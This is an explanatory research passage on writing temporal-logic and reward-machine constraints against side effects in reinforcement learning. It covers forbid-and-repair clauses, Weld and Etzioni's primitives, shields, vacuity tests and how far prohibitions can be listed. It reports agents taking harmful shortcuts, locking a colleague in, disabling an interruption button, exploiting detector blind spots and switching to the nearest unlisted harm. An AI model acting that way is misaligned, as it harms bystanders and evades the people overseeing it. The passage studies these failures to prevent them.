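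### Whether a harmful shortcut exists and whether training finds it

Optimisation favours a side effect only if the harmful behaviour has some advantage over the harmless alternatives. A robot that discounts future reward is indifferent between a route that breaks the vase and an equally short one that misses it. If the shortest route misses the vase, the vase is safe. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives general conditions under which an incomplete objective leads to harm. It describes the world as a set of attributes that a robot can raise or lower within a limit on what is feasible. At that limit, the robot can raise the attributes in its objective only by lowering others. The result also requires that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough to do serious harm.

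A coffee delivery task gives a robot less reason to change its surroundings than an objective that can increase without limit. The probability of completing the task cannot exceed 1, and the route has a minimum length. A robot that already delivers with certainty by the fastest route gains nothing from further changes. In a real building, however, few deliveries are certain, so the robot will often have some risk left to remove.

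The agent also has to discover the advantage. Ordinary trial and error will probably reveal that the vase route saves two steps, because it does so on every run, but the benefit of locking the door is harder to detect. A robot that never locks it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no failure in its first ten deliveries. Locking may also require several coordinated actions that earn nothing until the delivery, and such sparse rewards make any complicated policy hard to find. In one of Bacchiani's grid tasks, none of 28 agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula learned to satisfy it in up to two million episodes, while all 28 with intermediate rewards succeeded. Weak exploration can therefore protect the colleague for a while, but better training methods would remove that protection.

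Finally, the advantage has to appear during training. If nobody blocks the corridor in the simulator, locking the door earns nothing, so the robot has no reason to learn it. But if the simulator leaves out the vase, the robot learns the short route and then breaks the real vase.

In experiments with ordinary reward functions, agents have taken harmful shortcuts. In a box-pushing gridworld described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box straight into a corner is irreversible and earns a visible reward of 45, while pushing it sideways earns 43. A hidden penalty lowers the true score of the irreversible push to 35. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested two standard deep-learning agents on its side-effects environment, and both earned high visible rewards but scored poorly on the hidden measure. The designers built the shortcut into the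 environment, so the result doesn't indicate how common such shortcuts are elsewhere.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced an environment with patterns of living cells. The agents trained in it performed well but tended to cause large side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measured these side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. In one example, an agent that received a reward of 1 for entering a goal destroyed fragile green cells on the way. A reward machine for "F goal" could output the same reward, although the experiment did not use one.

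No published experiment appears to have trained agents on temporal-logic or reward-machine rewards and then measured damage to variables outside the vocabulary. Bacchiani's office experiments come closest. On a map with an equally good route around the decorations, every agent avoided them. But the formula in that experiment mentions decorations, so the experiment does not test what happens to things the formula omits.

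### Harmless policies that also satisfy the formula

A defender of these specifications can reply that many policies satisfy them without causing harm. This is true in the vase example, where the task does not require the damage. A designer can therefore ask for a policy that delivers the coffee and spares the vase without lowering the probability of satisfying the specification.

Training can produce a harmful policy even when most policies that satisfy the specification are harmless, because optimisation ranks policies by return, regardless of how many are harmless. Suppose that 100 routes satisfy the specification, of which 99 leave the vase intact and take 8 steps, while the other breaks it and takes 6. An agent that discounts future reward and finds all 100 routes will choose the one that breaks the vase, because it earns the reward sooner.

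In an undiscounted tie, the number of harmless policies matters more, but a policy is harmless only if it spares every object. Suppose the robot picks a satisfying policy at random, 99% of these policies spare any given object, and sparing one object is independent of sparing the others. With 100 fragile objects in the building, the chance that the robot spares them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

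The reply fails altogether in the locked-room example, because the only policies that satisfy the specification with probability 1 lock the colleague in. A harmless policy exists, but it delivers the coffee only 90% of the time, so a designer who asks for the highest satisfaction probability rules it out.

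## Clauses that forbid a change or require it to be undone

A designer who foresees that the robot might break the vase can add a restraint clause to the specification that either forbids the damage or requires the robot to undo it. The vocabulary then needs a proposition for the damage, such as "broken", which is true at every step when the vase is broken. The designer still has to choose among several clauses, because the English instruction "don't break the vase" leaves unclear what should happen if the vase starts out broken, or if the robot breaks it and glues it back together.

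### Four clauses about one vase

The simplest clause, G ¬broken, requires the vase to be intact at every position of the trace, including the first. If the vase is already broken at the start, the clause is false before the robot moves, and every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0. An agent rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula then has no incentive to fetch the coffee.

The clause ¬broken → G ¬broken means "if the vase is intact at the start, it stays intact". It is true of every run that starts with a broken vase, so only new damage violates it. But it also lets the robot repair a vase that was broken at the start and then break it again. The clause G(¬broken → G ¬broken) rules this out by requiring that once the vase is intact, it stays intact.

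A repair clause is less strict: ¬broken → F(¬broken ∧ ¬X true). The formula ¬X true holds only at the last position of a trace, so a vase that starts intact must be intact at the end but may be broken in between.

| What happens to the vase | G ¬broken | ¬broken → G ¬broken | G(¬broken → G ¬broken) | Repair clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays intact | true | true | true | true |
| Breaks and stays broken | false | false | false | false |
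| Breaks, then repaired | false | false | false | true |
| Broken from the start | false | true | true | true |
| Broken at the start, repaired, broken again | false | true | false | true |

In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study absolute prohibitions, where a given condition must stay false throughout the plan. A plan can be bound to fail well before the condition becomes true, so their planner learns during its search which states inevitably lead to it.

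*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) distinguishes prohibitions, such as a ban on emptying an apple orchard, from obligations, such as paying a cleaner within 30 steps. It adds that the distinction isn't fundamental, because negation turns one into the other. A ban on breaking a vase is also a duty to keep it intact. A repair clause permits the breakage but then requires the vase to be repaired.

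None of the four clauses refers to who broke the vase. If a colleague breaks it during the run, G ¬broken and both conditional prohibitions are false, and the robot loses its reward. If colleagues do this often, the robot can raise its satisfaction probability by locking them out of the room, so a clause against one side effect can create an incentive for another. The designer can avoid this by using a different proposition, robot_breaks, which is true only on a step where the robot's own move breaks the vase. The labelling function can include this proposition because it takes whole transitions as input. G ¬robot_breaks is unaffected by damage from before the run or damage caused by other people, but somebody has to write code that determines who caused each breakage.

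### Weld and Etzioni's two primitives

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives planners separate constraints to forbid damage and to require repair. In one example, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

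Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th of n actions. C is a logical sentence that may contain variables, such as f for a file. Weld and Etzioni define two constraints, which must hold for every way of replacing the variables with objects:

- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.
- **restore(C)**: if C is true in W₀, then either C is true in Wₙ or the goal implies that C is false.

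A designer would use dont-disturb for files the agent must never lose, and restore for files it may uncompress while working but should compress again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe if it guarantees every dont-disturb constraint and tidy if it guarantees every restore constraint.

Dont-disturb constraints take strict priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes strict priority over restore constraints. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the request. But it should carry out a command even when doing so requires leaving one file uncompressed.

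Because both definitions refer back to the initial state, an agent doesn't have to fix problems that existed before it started. If a constraint protects the privacy of a set of files and one is already readable by everyone, the agent doesn't have to protect that file. For the same reason, dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Constraints that require a condition to hold throughout, like G ¬broken, can contradict each other, and Weld and Etzioni point out that in their first-order language no algorithm can determine in every case whether they do.

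They also write dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) to forbid any change to a predicate P. Under their definition, this constraint forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true in W₀. Two separate constraints, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), have the intended effect.

### How a planner applies them

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions one at a time. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects E with each dont-disturb constraint C and works out the conditions R under which E would violate C. For example, if the effect makes P false and the constraint is dont-disturb(P ∨ Q), then R is ¬Q. If a violation is possible, the planner has four options:

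- **Disavow.** If E was already true in the initial state, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it.
- **Confront.** If the action has the effect E only when some condition S holds, the planner adds a subgoal to make S false before the action.
- **Evade.** The planner arranges for R to be false after the action, so that E no longer violates C.
- **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the subgoal.

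In the disk example, the constraint is that each file either still exists or is on backup tape. The planner considers deleting paper.tex, which would violate the constraint if the file isn't on tape. It can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start. It can't confront it either, because the delete command removes the file unconditionally. It must either evade the violation by copying the file to tape or refuse the deletion. Checking an action against a constraint is fast, taking time proportional to the number of the action's effects times the length of the constraint. However, refusing actions may force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, and the search may never end.

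The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring every restore constraint. It then adds cleanup goals for whatever the plan disturbs, tries them one at a time and drops any it can't achieve. For instance, to print a compressed file, the planner uncompresses it, prints it and compresses it again.

This procedure can miss a plan that avoids a permanent mess. Suppose two actions would achieve the goal and only one of them makes such a mess. If the first phase picks that action, the second phase can't repair the damage and doesn't revisit the choice. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they tried, and they give two reasons: most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and the planner can usually achieve cleanup goals in any order. Neither reason applies to irreversible damage, such as a broken vase that the robot can't mend.

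The method also relies on strong assumptions: the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a single predictable outcome. Weld and Etzioni list relaxing the first two among the open problems. Another is how to handle resources that a task legitimately uses up, such as the eggs in an omelet. A constraint to use as few eggs as possible might force the planner to examine every plan. They also consider constraints on other people's actions, which would take an extra argument naming the people concerned. But the agent doesn't know what those people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while somebody is still working.

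### The same constraints in temporal logic

Weld and Etzioni considered temporal logic and rejected it as elegant but computationally intractable, because the agent would have to prove each action harmless before taking it. A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to prove anything in advance, because it can learn from rewards that depend on the formula. Once the vocabulary has a proposition c for C, both primitives have short translations into LTLf:

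- dont-disturb(C) becomes c → G c.
- restore(C) becomes c → F(c ∧ ¬X true), which the author leaves out if the goal implies ¬c.

When c is "intact", these are the conditional prohibition and the repair clause from the table. LTLf has no variables, so a constraint on all files has to be written as one clause per file.

The translation loses the order of priority. If the author joins the goal and all the clauses with ∧, one failure makes the whole formula false. Suppose the robot can deliver the coffee only by leaving open a door that was closed at the start. Weld and Etzioni's planner would deliver the coffee and leave the door open. An agent given the combined formula can't satisfy it, so it gets no reward for the delivery.

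Numerical rewards can recover part of the order. A reward machine could give 1 for a delivery with everything restored, 0.8 for a delivery that leaves the door open, 0 for no delivery and a negative reward for violating dont-disturb. When outcomes are certain, these numbers rank the four cases as Weld and Etzioni would. When outcomes are uncertain, the robot prefers a 90% chance of delivering with everything restored to a guaranteed delivery that leaves the door open, although delivery is supposed to take priority over restoring things.

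### Enforcing a clause during learning

The simplest method, used in the coffee task's reward machine, is to end the episode without reward when the robot steps on a decoration. But standing still also earns 0, so a robot with no other way to earn a reward will take any risk with the decorations. If the only route to the office carries a 40% chance of breaking one, the route has an expected return of 0.6 without discounting, and the robot takes it. Giving dont-disturb priority over the goal would require the robot to refuse.

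A penalty K for the breakage makes the robot refuse if 0.6 − 0.4K is below 0, which happens when K is above 1.5. If the risk is 1%, K has to exceed 99, and no fixed penalty makes the robot refuse at every level of risk.

A repair clause needs a different machine, one that doesn't end the episode when the damage happens, so that the robot has a chance to undo it. For a vase that starts intact, the author can add one state for "coffee delivered, vase still broken". The machine leaves that state and gives a reward of 1 at the first label that doesn't contain "broken".

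Under this clause, the robot may break the vase on purpose. If a repair takes one step on the spot, the route through the vase takes 7 steps. With γ = 0.9, that route returns 0.9⁶ = 0.531, compared with 0.478 for the detour, so the robot breaks the vase and mends it. This is harmless only if a mended vase is as good as an unbroken one.

#### Restraining bolts

The designer of a restraining bolt needs to know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are, because a bolt reward of 1 would have little influence on an agent that earns 100 for breaking the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues say that choosing the scale of the bolt's rewards is important, but they don't address it in their paper.

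In one simulated test, an agent playing the video game Breakout earned rewards for hitting bricks, and the bolt required it to clear the columns from left to right. The same bolt worked on two agents, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also fire at bricks. In the robot waiter example, with two guests, the agent learned a policy that satisfied the bolt's specification after about a minute of simulation.

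These results do not guarantee that the agent will obey the bolt's constraints. De Giacomo and colleagues state that it may violate them during and after training, since someone can write constraints that the agent is unable to meet. Verifying a trained policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the features the bolt uses.

#### Shields

A shield controls the agent's actions directly, either by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from or by replacing each unsafe action it picks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training from a temporal-logic formula and a coarse model of the environment, called an abstraction. They treat safety as a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any response that the abstraction allows. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid ever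 violating the formula afterwards, whatever the environment does.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it, so the shield prevents the controller from opening it when the level is above 93 litres, up to three seconds before the tank could overflow.

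Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the formula holds during and after training, as long as the real environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it removes an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could make a violation unavoidable. The shield's decision does not depend on how likely the violation is, so it would keep the coffee robot off a route with a 1% risk as well as one with a 40% risk. This gives the prohibition strict priority over the goal, which no fixed penalty achieves, but it may leave the robot with no way to deliver the coffee. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method's benefits and drawbacks.

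Shields of this kind work only for safety properties, which are formulas whose every violation is final after some finite number of steps. The clause ¬broken → G ¬broken is a safety property because once the vase breaks, no later step can undo the violation. A repair clause without a deadline isn't one, because the robot could always mend the vase later. Adding a deadline, such as "mend it within 30 steps", makes it a safety property that a shield can enforce. In the office, the abstraction also has to include the fact that driving into the vase breaks it. Otherwise, the shield treats the vase's cell as bare floor.

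### Whether the clause had any effect

A specification with a restraint clause may hold in every run even if the clause never influenced the robot. In formal verification, a formula is vacuously true if it is true and part of it does not affect whether it is true. Bacchiani (September 2026) measured this for trained agents.

The measurement asks whether a successful run would still succeed if part of the formula were harder to satisfy. In FrozenLake, the agent has to reach a goal and avoid holes, and if it ever steps on a square called "act", it has to visit a reset square at the same time or later:

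F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

To test whether the proposition "reset" matters, Bacchiani replaces it with "false", as if resetting were impossible. The last clause then becomes G ¬act. A run that never touches the act square still satisfies the new formula, so "reset" was irrelevant to its success, while a run that touches the square and then resets fails the new formula, so it needed the reset. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its satisfying runs in which the tested part was irrelevant.

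A high score may result from the agent's choices or from the environment. Bacchiani therefore also computes the lowest score any policy could have while satisfying the formula with at least a given probability. In FrozenLake, the minimum is 0, because a path through both squares reaches the goal in the same eight moves.

The score doesn't help with a bare prohibition such as G ¬decoration. The harder version replaces "decoration" with "true", which makes the formula impossible to satisfy, so the score is 0 for every policy. Comparing agents trained on different rewards is more informative for such clauses. Bacchiani used the ordinary task reward, a reward for satisfying the formula, and the formula reward with intermediate rewards added.

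In Bacchiani's office experiment, all the agents took the free route around the decorations, regardless of which of the three rewards they were trained on. Some of these agents had a reward that did not depend on the formula, so the result doesn't show that training on the clause taught any agent to avoid decorations.

The taxi task had a clause closer to a repair clause, which required the taxi to visit a maintenance location after entering a maintenance-warning situation. Bacchiani trained five agents per reward, and all of them avoided the warning. They therefore satisfied the clause, but their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have gone for maintenance after a warning. Likewise, a robot that never breaks a vase satisfies the repair clause without learning to mend one.

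In the interruption environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent scores higher on average if it disables the interruption. The direct path to the goal crosses a square that freezes the agent there for the rest of the episode with probability 0.5. A button on a longer path disables the interruption. Reaching the goal adds 50 to the score, and each step subtracts 1. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the direct path takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, while the path with the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. In the original environment, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an interrupted agent scores −100. The direct path therefore scores (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average, compared with 38 for the path with the button.

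An agent rewarded only for satisfying F goal can do so with certainty by pressing the button, which explains why 47 of Bacchiani's 50 task-only agents pressed it. None of the agents rewarded for satisfying F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed did. They satisfied this formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible when the interruption stops half of all runs. The clause against pressing the button therefore lowered the best satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.5. In the earlier example of the locked room, a clause against locking the door would lower it from 1 to 0.9.

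### Why retraining without the clause may settle nothing

One way to test whether a clause influenced training is to delete it, retrain the agent and compare the two policies. Bacchiani proves a theorem that limits this test. Suppose every trace that satisfies a stronger formula also satisfies a weaker one, as with "deliver the coffee and avoid decorations" and "deliver the coffee". If the reward depends only on satisfaction and some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1, that policy is optimal for both.

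Every run of the policy satisfies the stronger formula and therefore the weaker one, so the policy satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1, the maximum possible. The result also holds with Bacchiani's intermediate rewards, because they don't change which policies are optimal.

In the office, the careful detour is optimal with or without the decoration clause. Deleting the clause makes additional policies optimal, including careless ones, so the theorem does not imply that the clause is useless. An agent trained without the clause may still take the detour, and if it breaks a decoration instead, the reason may be only how the algorithm breaks ties.

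The theorem applies only if some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty and rewards are undiscounted. In the button environment, no policy satisfies that formula with certainty, and deleting the clause changes which policy is best. With a discount factor below 1, an agent rewarded only for delivery strictly prefers the shorter route through the vase. Adding a clause that forbids breaking the vase then changes the optimal policy, so comparing agents trained with and without it would be informative.

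Bacchiani shows that a better-designed comparison can detect an effect even without discounting. In FrozenLake, one formula required a visit to the act square and another forbade it, so neither implied the other. All fifty agents trained on each formula learned to satisfy it, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. All of Bacchiani's learning experiments used grids or other models small enough for a program to compute the optimal policy exactly, so the results don't show how often clauses are idle in larger systems.

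### What a satisfied clause proves

If a policy satisfies G ¬decoration with probability 1, the label "decoration" never appears in its runs in the environment for which that probability was computed or measured. If the labelling function is accurate and the robot works in that same environment, this is all the owner of the decorations needs to know, whether the robot avoids them because of the clause or because the free route happens to miss them.

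Why the robot avoids the decorations matters when the environment changes. If only its task reward kept it away from them, it may drive over them after somebody puts a desk across the free detour and the robot trains again in the new layout. Bacchiani recommends testing a policy in situations that trigger the clause. For the decorations, this means blocking the free detour, and for a repair clause, starting the robot next to a vase it has just knocked over.

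With a shield, a satisfied clause may be even weaker evidence about the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues note that when a shield replaces unsafe actions, the agent may go on choosing them after training, so the shield has to stay in place. The vase then stays intact in every run, but the robot may break it on the next delivery if somebody removes the shield.

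## How far prohibitions can be listed

A restraint clause protects only what its author has listed. To protect a whole building this way, the author has to think of every harm in advance and have a working detector for each one. When a new prohibition rules out one shortcut, the robot may also switch to a similar one that isn't listed.

### Counting clauses

If the author can judge each variable on its own, the list grows only as fast as the number of variables. For example, 20 yes-or-no variables need at most 20 clauses. The clauses are short and nearly identical, so a program could write them from an inventory.

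Some changes are harmful only in combination. It may be acceptable to switch off the sprinklers during a repair, or to wedge open a fire door while someone carries boxes through, but doing both at once could let a fire spread. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If acceptability can depend on all 20 variables together, whoever writes the specification has to judge every combination, which would take about 12 days at one second each.

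The author doesn't need a separate clause for every judgement, though. The single clause G ¬(sprinklers_off ∧ door_wedged) rules out 262,144 of the joint values. If the author knows that no harm involves more than two variables, they only need to check the 20 variables and their 190 pairs. The figure of a million applies to an author who knows nothing about how the variables interact.

### Clean-up duties and the size of the automaton

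A long list of plain prohibitions hardly enlarges the automaton. G ¬p₁ ∧ … ∧ G ¬pₖ is equivalent to G ¬(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ), so for any k the automaton needs only a "no violation so far" state and a shared failure state. Conditional prohibitions of the form c → G c need more states if the starting conditions vary, because the states must record which objects were intact at the start.

Duties to clean up need larger automata. They often have the form G(a → F b), like the FrozenLake clause about the reset square. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) lists this formula as the "response" template in Declare, a language for describing business processes. Suppose the robot may open any of k doors but has to close each one again, and the labels record only the moments when a door opens or closes. The automaton must then track which doors still need closing. There are 2ᵏ possible sets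 of such doors, so ten doors require 1,024 states.

No smaller deterministic automaton can check the formula. Suppose that two partial runs leave different sets of doors to close, so that some door is still open after run A but not after run B. If both runs continue with the same labels, in which the robot closes exactly the doors left open in run B, then run B satisfies the formula and run A violates it. An automaton that was in the same state after both partial runs would accept both completed runs or reject both, so it would be wrong about one of them.

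The growth depends partly on the choice of propositions. If the labels show at every step which doors are open, and all the doors start closed, the author can require that no door be open at the last position. Two states are enough to check this, because only the latest label matters.

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, describe the same growth for reward machines whose subtasks the agent can complete in any order. N subtasks need 2ᴺ machine states, and the agent may have to explore up to N! orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten subtasks. They call writing such machines by hand "tedious and error-prone". In their more compact notation, one number counts the subtasks left. A program has to expand this notation before the agent can learn from it, so they also developed an algorithm that learns one policy per subtask and another for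 choosing the order. In their experiments it scaled better than existing methods. However, their counters can only go down, so they can't track the work a robot adds when it opens another door.

Another remedy is to put independent sub-goals in separate machines, as Parac and Ardon instruct the language model that writes their reward machines to do. Ten doors then need ten machines with two states each. There are still 1,024 combinations, but nobody has to write them all out. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) makes a similar point about automata in general, which is that an automaton may have exponentially many states, but a program can store each one in a number of bits that grows only linearly, such as ten bits for the ten doors.

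Tools that compute strategies from formulas also use this structure. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) describes symbolic encodings that are exponentially smaller than an explicit list of states. Li, Xiao and colleagues designed the method in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) for large conjunctions of small formulas, which they say are common in practice. The method solves the parts first and then combines the results, discarding what it can as it goes. In the worst case, it still has to combine everything.

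The size matters more when a program has to learn the machine from examples. *FORM* (2025) gives a formula for the number of candidate rules one such learner must consider. With one rule allowed per pair of states, the formula gives about 42 million candidates for a machine with 1,024 working states and 20 propositions.

### What an author foresees

Suppose 100 harms are possible and the author foresees each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that the list is complete is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The 0.95 is an assumption made for illustration.

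The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an author who has never visited the building may overlook everything in one room. In the extreme case, the author has a 95% chance of foreseeing all 100 harms and otherwise foresees none. The expected number of missed harms is five with or without independence, so it is a safer guide than the 0.6% chance of a complete list.

A second author helps if the two overlook different harms. If each independently misses 5% of harms, the chance that both miss a given harm is 0.25%, and the chance that their combined list is complete rises to 78%. Two people with the same training will probably overlook many of the same harms, so the real gain would be smaller.

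An incomplete list can still prevent most of the damage if a few harms account for most of it. An author with the same 0.95 chance of listing each harm has a 60% chance of listing all ten of the worst. If extra care raises the chance per harm to 0.999, the chance of listing all ten rises to 99%. But the author has to know which harms are the worst, and can't rank harms they haven't thought of.

In a small, closed environment, a program can find every change an action can cause, as long as the model includes it. The office grid with one vase has 216 states and four actions, so a program can check all 864 cases and report every action that changes something other than the robot's position. The author can then decide which changes to forbid. Engineers can do something similar for a water tank with one valve.

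### Harms that the detector misses

A clause needs a proposition for the harm, and it is only as good as the detector behind that proposition.

The detection rate needed to deter the robot depends on how much it gains by breaking the rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through the vase returns 0.590 and the detour 0.478. Suppose that the detector catches each breakage with probability d, and that a detected breakage ends the episode without reward. The vase route then returns 0.590 × (1 − d), which is less than the detour's return when d is above 0.19. Even a detector that misses four out of five breakages would therefore make the detour the better choice.

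This works only if the robot can't predict when the detector will miss a broken vase. If the detector always fails in a dark corridor, a robot that learns this can break vases there without being penalized, even if the detector is right 99% of the time.

False alarms can give a robot a reason to hurry, even if it was trained without discounting. If the detector wrongly reports a broken vase on 1% of steps and each report ends the episode, a careful robot completes a 100-step errand only 37% of the time. Every extra step adds to the risk, so the false alarms work like a discount factor of 0.99. To finish sooner, the robot may go through something fragile that the list omits.

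Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that have to act without access to the true labels. In one gridworld, an agent has to fetch a package and bring it home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the intersection. Agents that treated the detector's best guess as the truth often reversed through the red light to save time, even though they received the penalty during training, when rewards came from the true labels. Li and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the agents' inability to represent their uncertainty about whether they had run the light.

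Agents that use probabilities can also go wrong if they treat repeated readings as independent. In another example, a mining robot believes there is a 0.3 probability that a cell contains gold. If it digs there k times and treats each dig as an independent chance, its belief that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two digs. The true probability stays at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold.

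The same independence error can make an agent neglect a clean-up duty. In a kitchen task, each chore had a small chance of being done already, and the agent couldn't check without entering the kitchen. Agents that made the error often stayed in the foyer while their estimate of the probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

The method that worked best in these tests estimates the reward machine's state directly from the whole history. It did about as well as an agent with access to the true labels. But it needs training data for the particular task, and Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn. These probably include serious accidents. General-purpose models may help, since GPT-4o, without any training on the traffic-light task, labelled its images almost as well as a purpose-built classifier.

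Noise causes a further problem when a program learns the specification itself. Parac and colleagues point out that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detection, and that detection errors lead them to learn the wrong machine. Their own method, Prob-IRM, accepts uncertain examples and performed about as well as methods that used handwritten machines. It looks for the machine with the lowest score, which is the length of the machine's rules plus a penalty for each example they fail to explain. The penalty is smaller for uncertain examples. A machine that leaves out a prohibition could therefore score lower than one that includes it if only a few uncertain examples support the prohibition.

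### One formula for a whole class of objects

An LTLf specification for a building with 1,000 vases seems to need 1,000 propositions. First-order logic is more concise because it has quantifiers such as ∀ ("for all"). The formula G ∀v (vase(v) → intact(v)) requires every vase to be intact throughout, however many there are.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas of this kind as rewards. In its warehouse example, one condition requires the robot to be within a distance r of a given point, carrying the object with ID "H123", with a weight below 10. A general-purpose solver replaces the labelling function and evaluates the formula directly from the state variables, so nobody has to program a detector for each part of the condition. The rest of the method is unchanged, because a program replaces each first-order condition with a single proposition and translates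 the result into an automaton as usual.

The full logic is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues therefore drop the operators that refer to a variable's value at the next step, which they consider unnecessary for rewards. These operators would have been useful for side effects, because without them a clause can't directly express that a box's next position equals its current one.

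The quantifiers also have to stay inside the temporal operators. This rules out ∀v (intact(v) → G intact(v)), the natural way to apply Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb to every vase at once. Storing the initial values in the environment's state gets around both restrictions. If intact₀(v) records whether vase v was intact at the start, the clause becomes G ∀v (intact₀(v) → intact(v)). The automaton then needs only two states, because it doesn't have to track the initial values itself.

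First-order formulas thus largely remove the need to list objects of the same kind one by one, but they help less with anticipating which kinds need protection. A clause about vases doesn't protect a laptop, and a clause about all fragile objects protects both only if the state records which objects are fragile. Olivieri and colleagues tested their method on parking a simulated car and moving a robot arm to target points, but did not measure side effects.

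### The next unlisted shortcut

An agent barred from one shortcut may look for another. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They extend the penalty to any drug that the AI administers by force. It then plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, later to pay people to do it, and finally to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each plan serves the same goal by means similar to those of the previous plan.

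The locked-room example can go the same way. Suppose the robot is trained without discounting and has three ways to keep its colleague out of the corridor:

| Prohibited so far | Best remaining behaviour | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lock the colleague in | 1 |
| Locking | Push a cabinet against the door | 0.99 |
| Locking and the cabinet | Set off the fire alarm to clear the floor | 0.97 |
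| All three | Deliver the coffee and accept the risk | 0.9 |

The first two prohibitions don't stop the robot from interfering with people, and the second arguably makes things worse, because the alarm disturbs the whole floor. When the robot can substitute one harm for another like this, a list that covers 95 of 100 harms may prevent very little. But if the five missing harms bring the robot no advantage, leaving them out may make no difference. The share of harms a list covers is therefore a poor measure of how well the list works.

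It helps to prohibit the outcome instead of the method. The clause G colleague_can_leave covers the lock, the cabinet and any other way of trapping the colleague, but it doesn't cover the fire alarm.

Yudkowsky's argument has three conditions. The agent must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that blocking one option leads it to similar ones. The domain must be too rich for people to be sure they have described all the alternatives. And people must be unable to specify exactly what they value in that domain. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a person can check that no other square is a near-substitute for the centre. Chess fails the third, because a program can identify a win exactly, so nobody has to keep prohibiting bad ways of winning.

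Substitution also stops once the best remaining option is harmless. In the original vase example, one clause is enough because the next best route is the detour. A real building is likely to offer more shortcuts.

Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed the fleet that won a national championship in a space-battle game in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules extensively, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with much the same strategy, after it found that the rules allowed players to destroy their own ships.

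Researchers train agents on formulas that join a goal to a list of prohibitions. This approach maximises an objective and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article largely agrees with its diagnosis but doubts that anyone will build systems this way, because the approach looks doomed. The article recommends listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not.

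*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that the agent learn from the list of prohibitions. A cleaning robot forbidden to break white vases breaks a blue one, and when blue vases are forbidden too, it breaks a red one. A better robot would treat these prohibitions as examples and infer that it shouldn't break any vase. More ambitiously, it might infer from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it shouldn't lock up small children.

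One commenter argues that neural networks tend to learn the simpler rule, which here is the rule about all vases. Another replies that this fails when the wrong rule is simpler. For example, if people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest explanation of all the rewards. The post's author has since said they no longer really agree with it. The proposal also gives up some of the appeal of a formal specification, because people can't read a rule inferred by a network the way they can read a formula.

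### Agent-C

Lists of prohibitions are more practical for language-model agents that work through software tools, because the set of tools is fixed and every call passes through a program that can check it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order and content of these calls.

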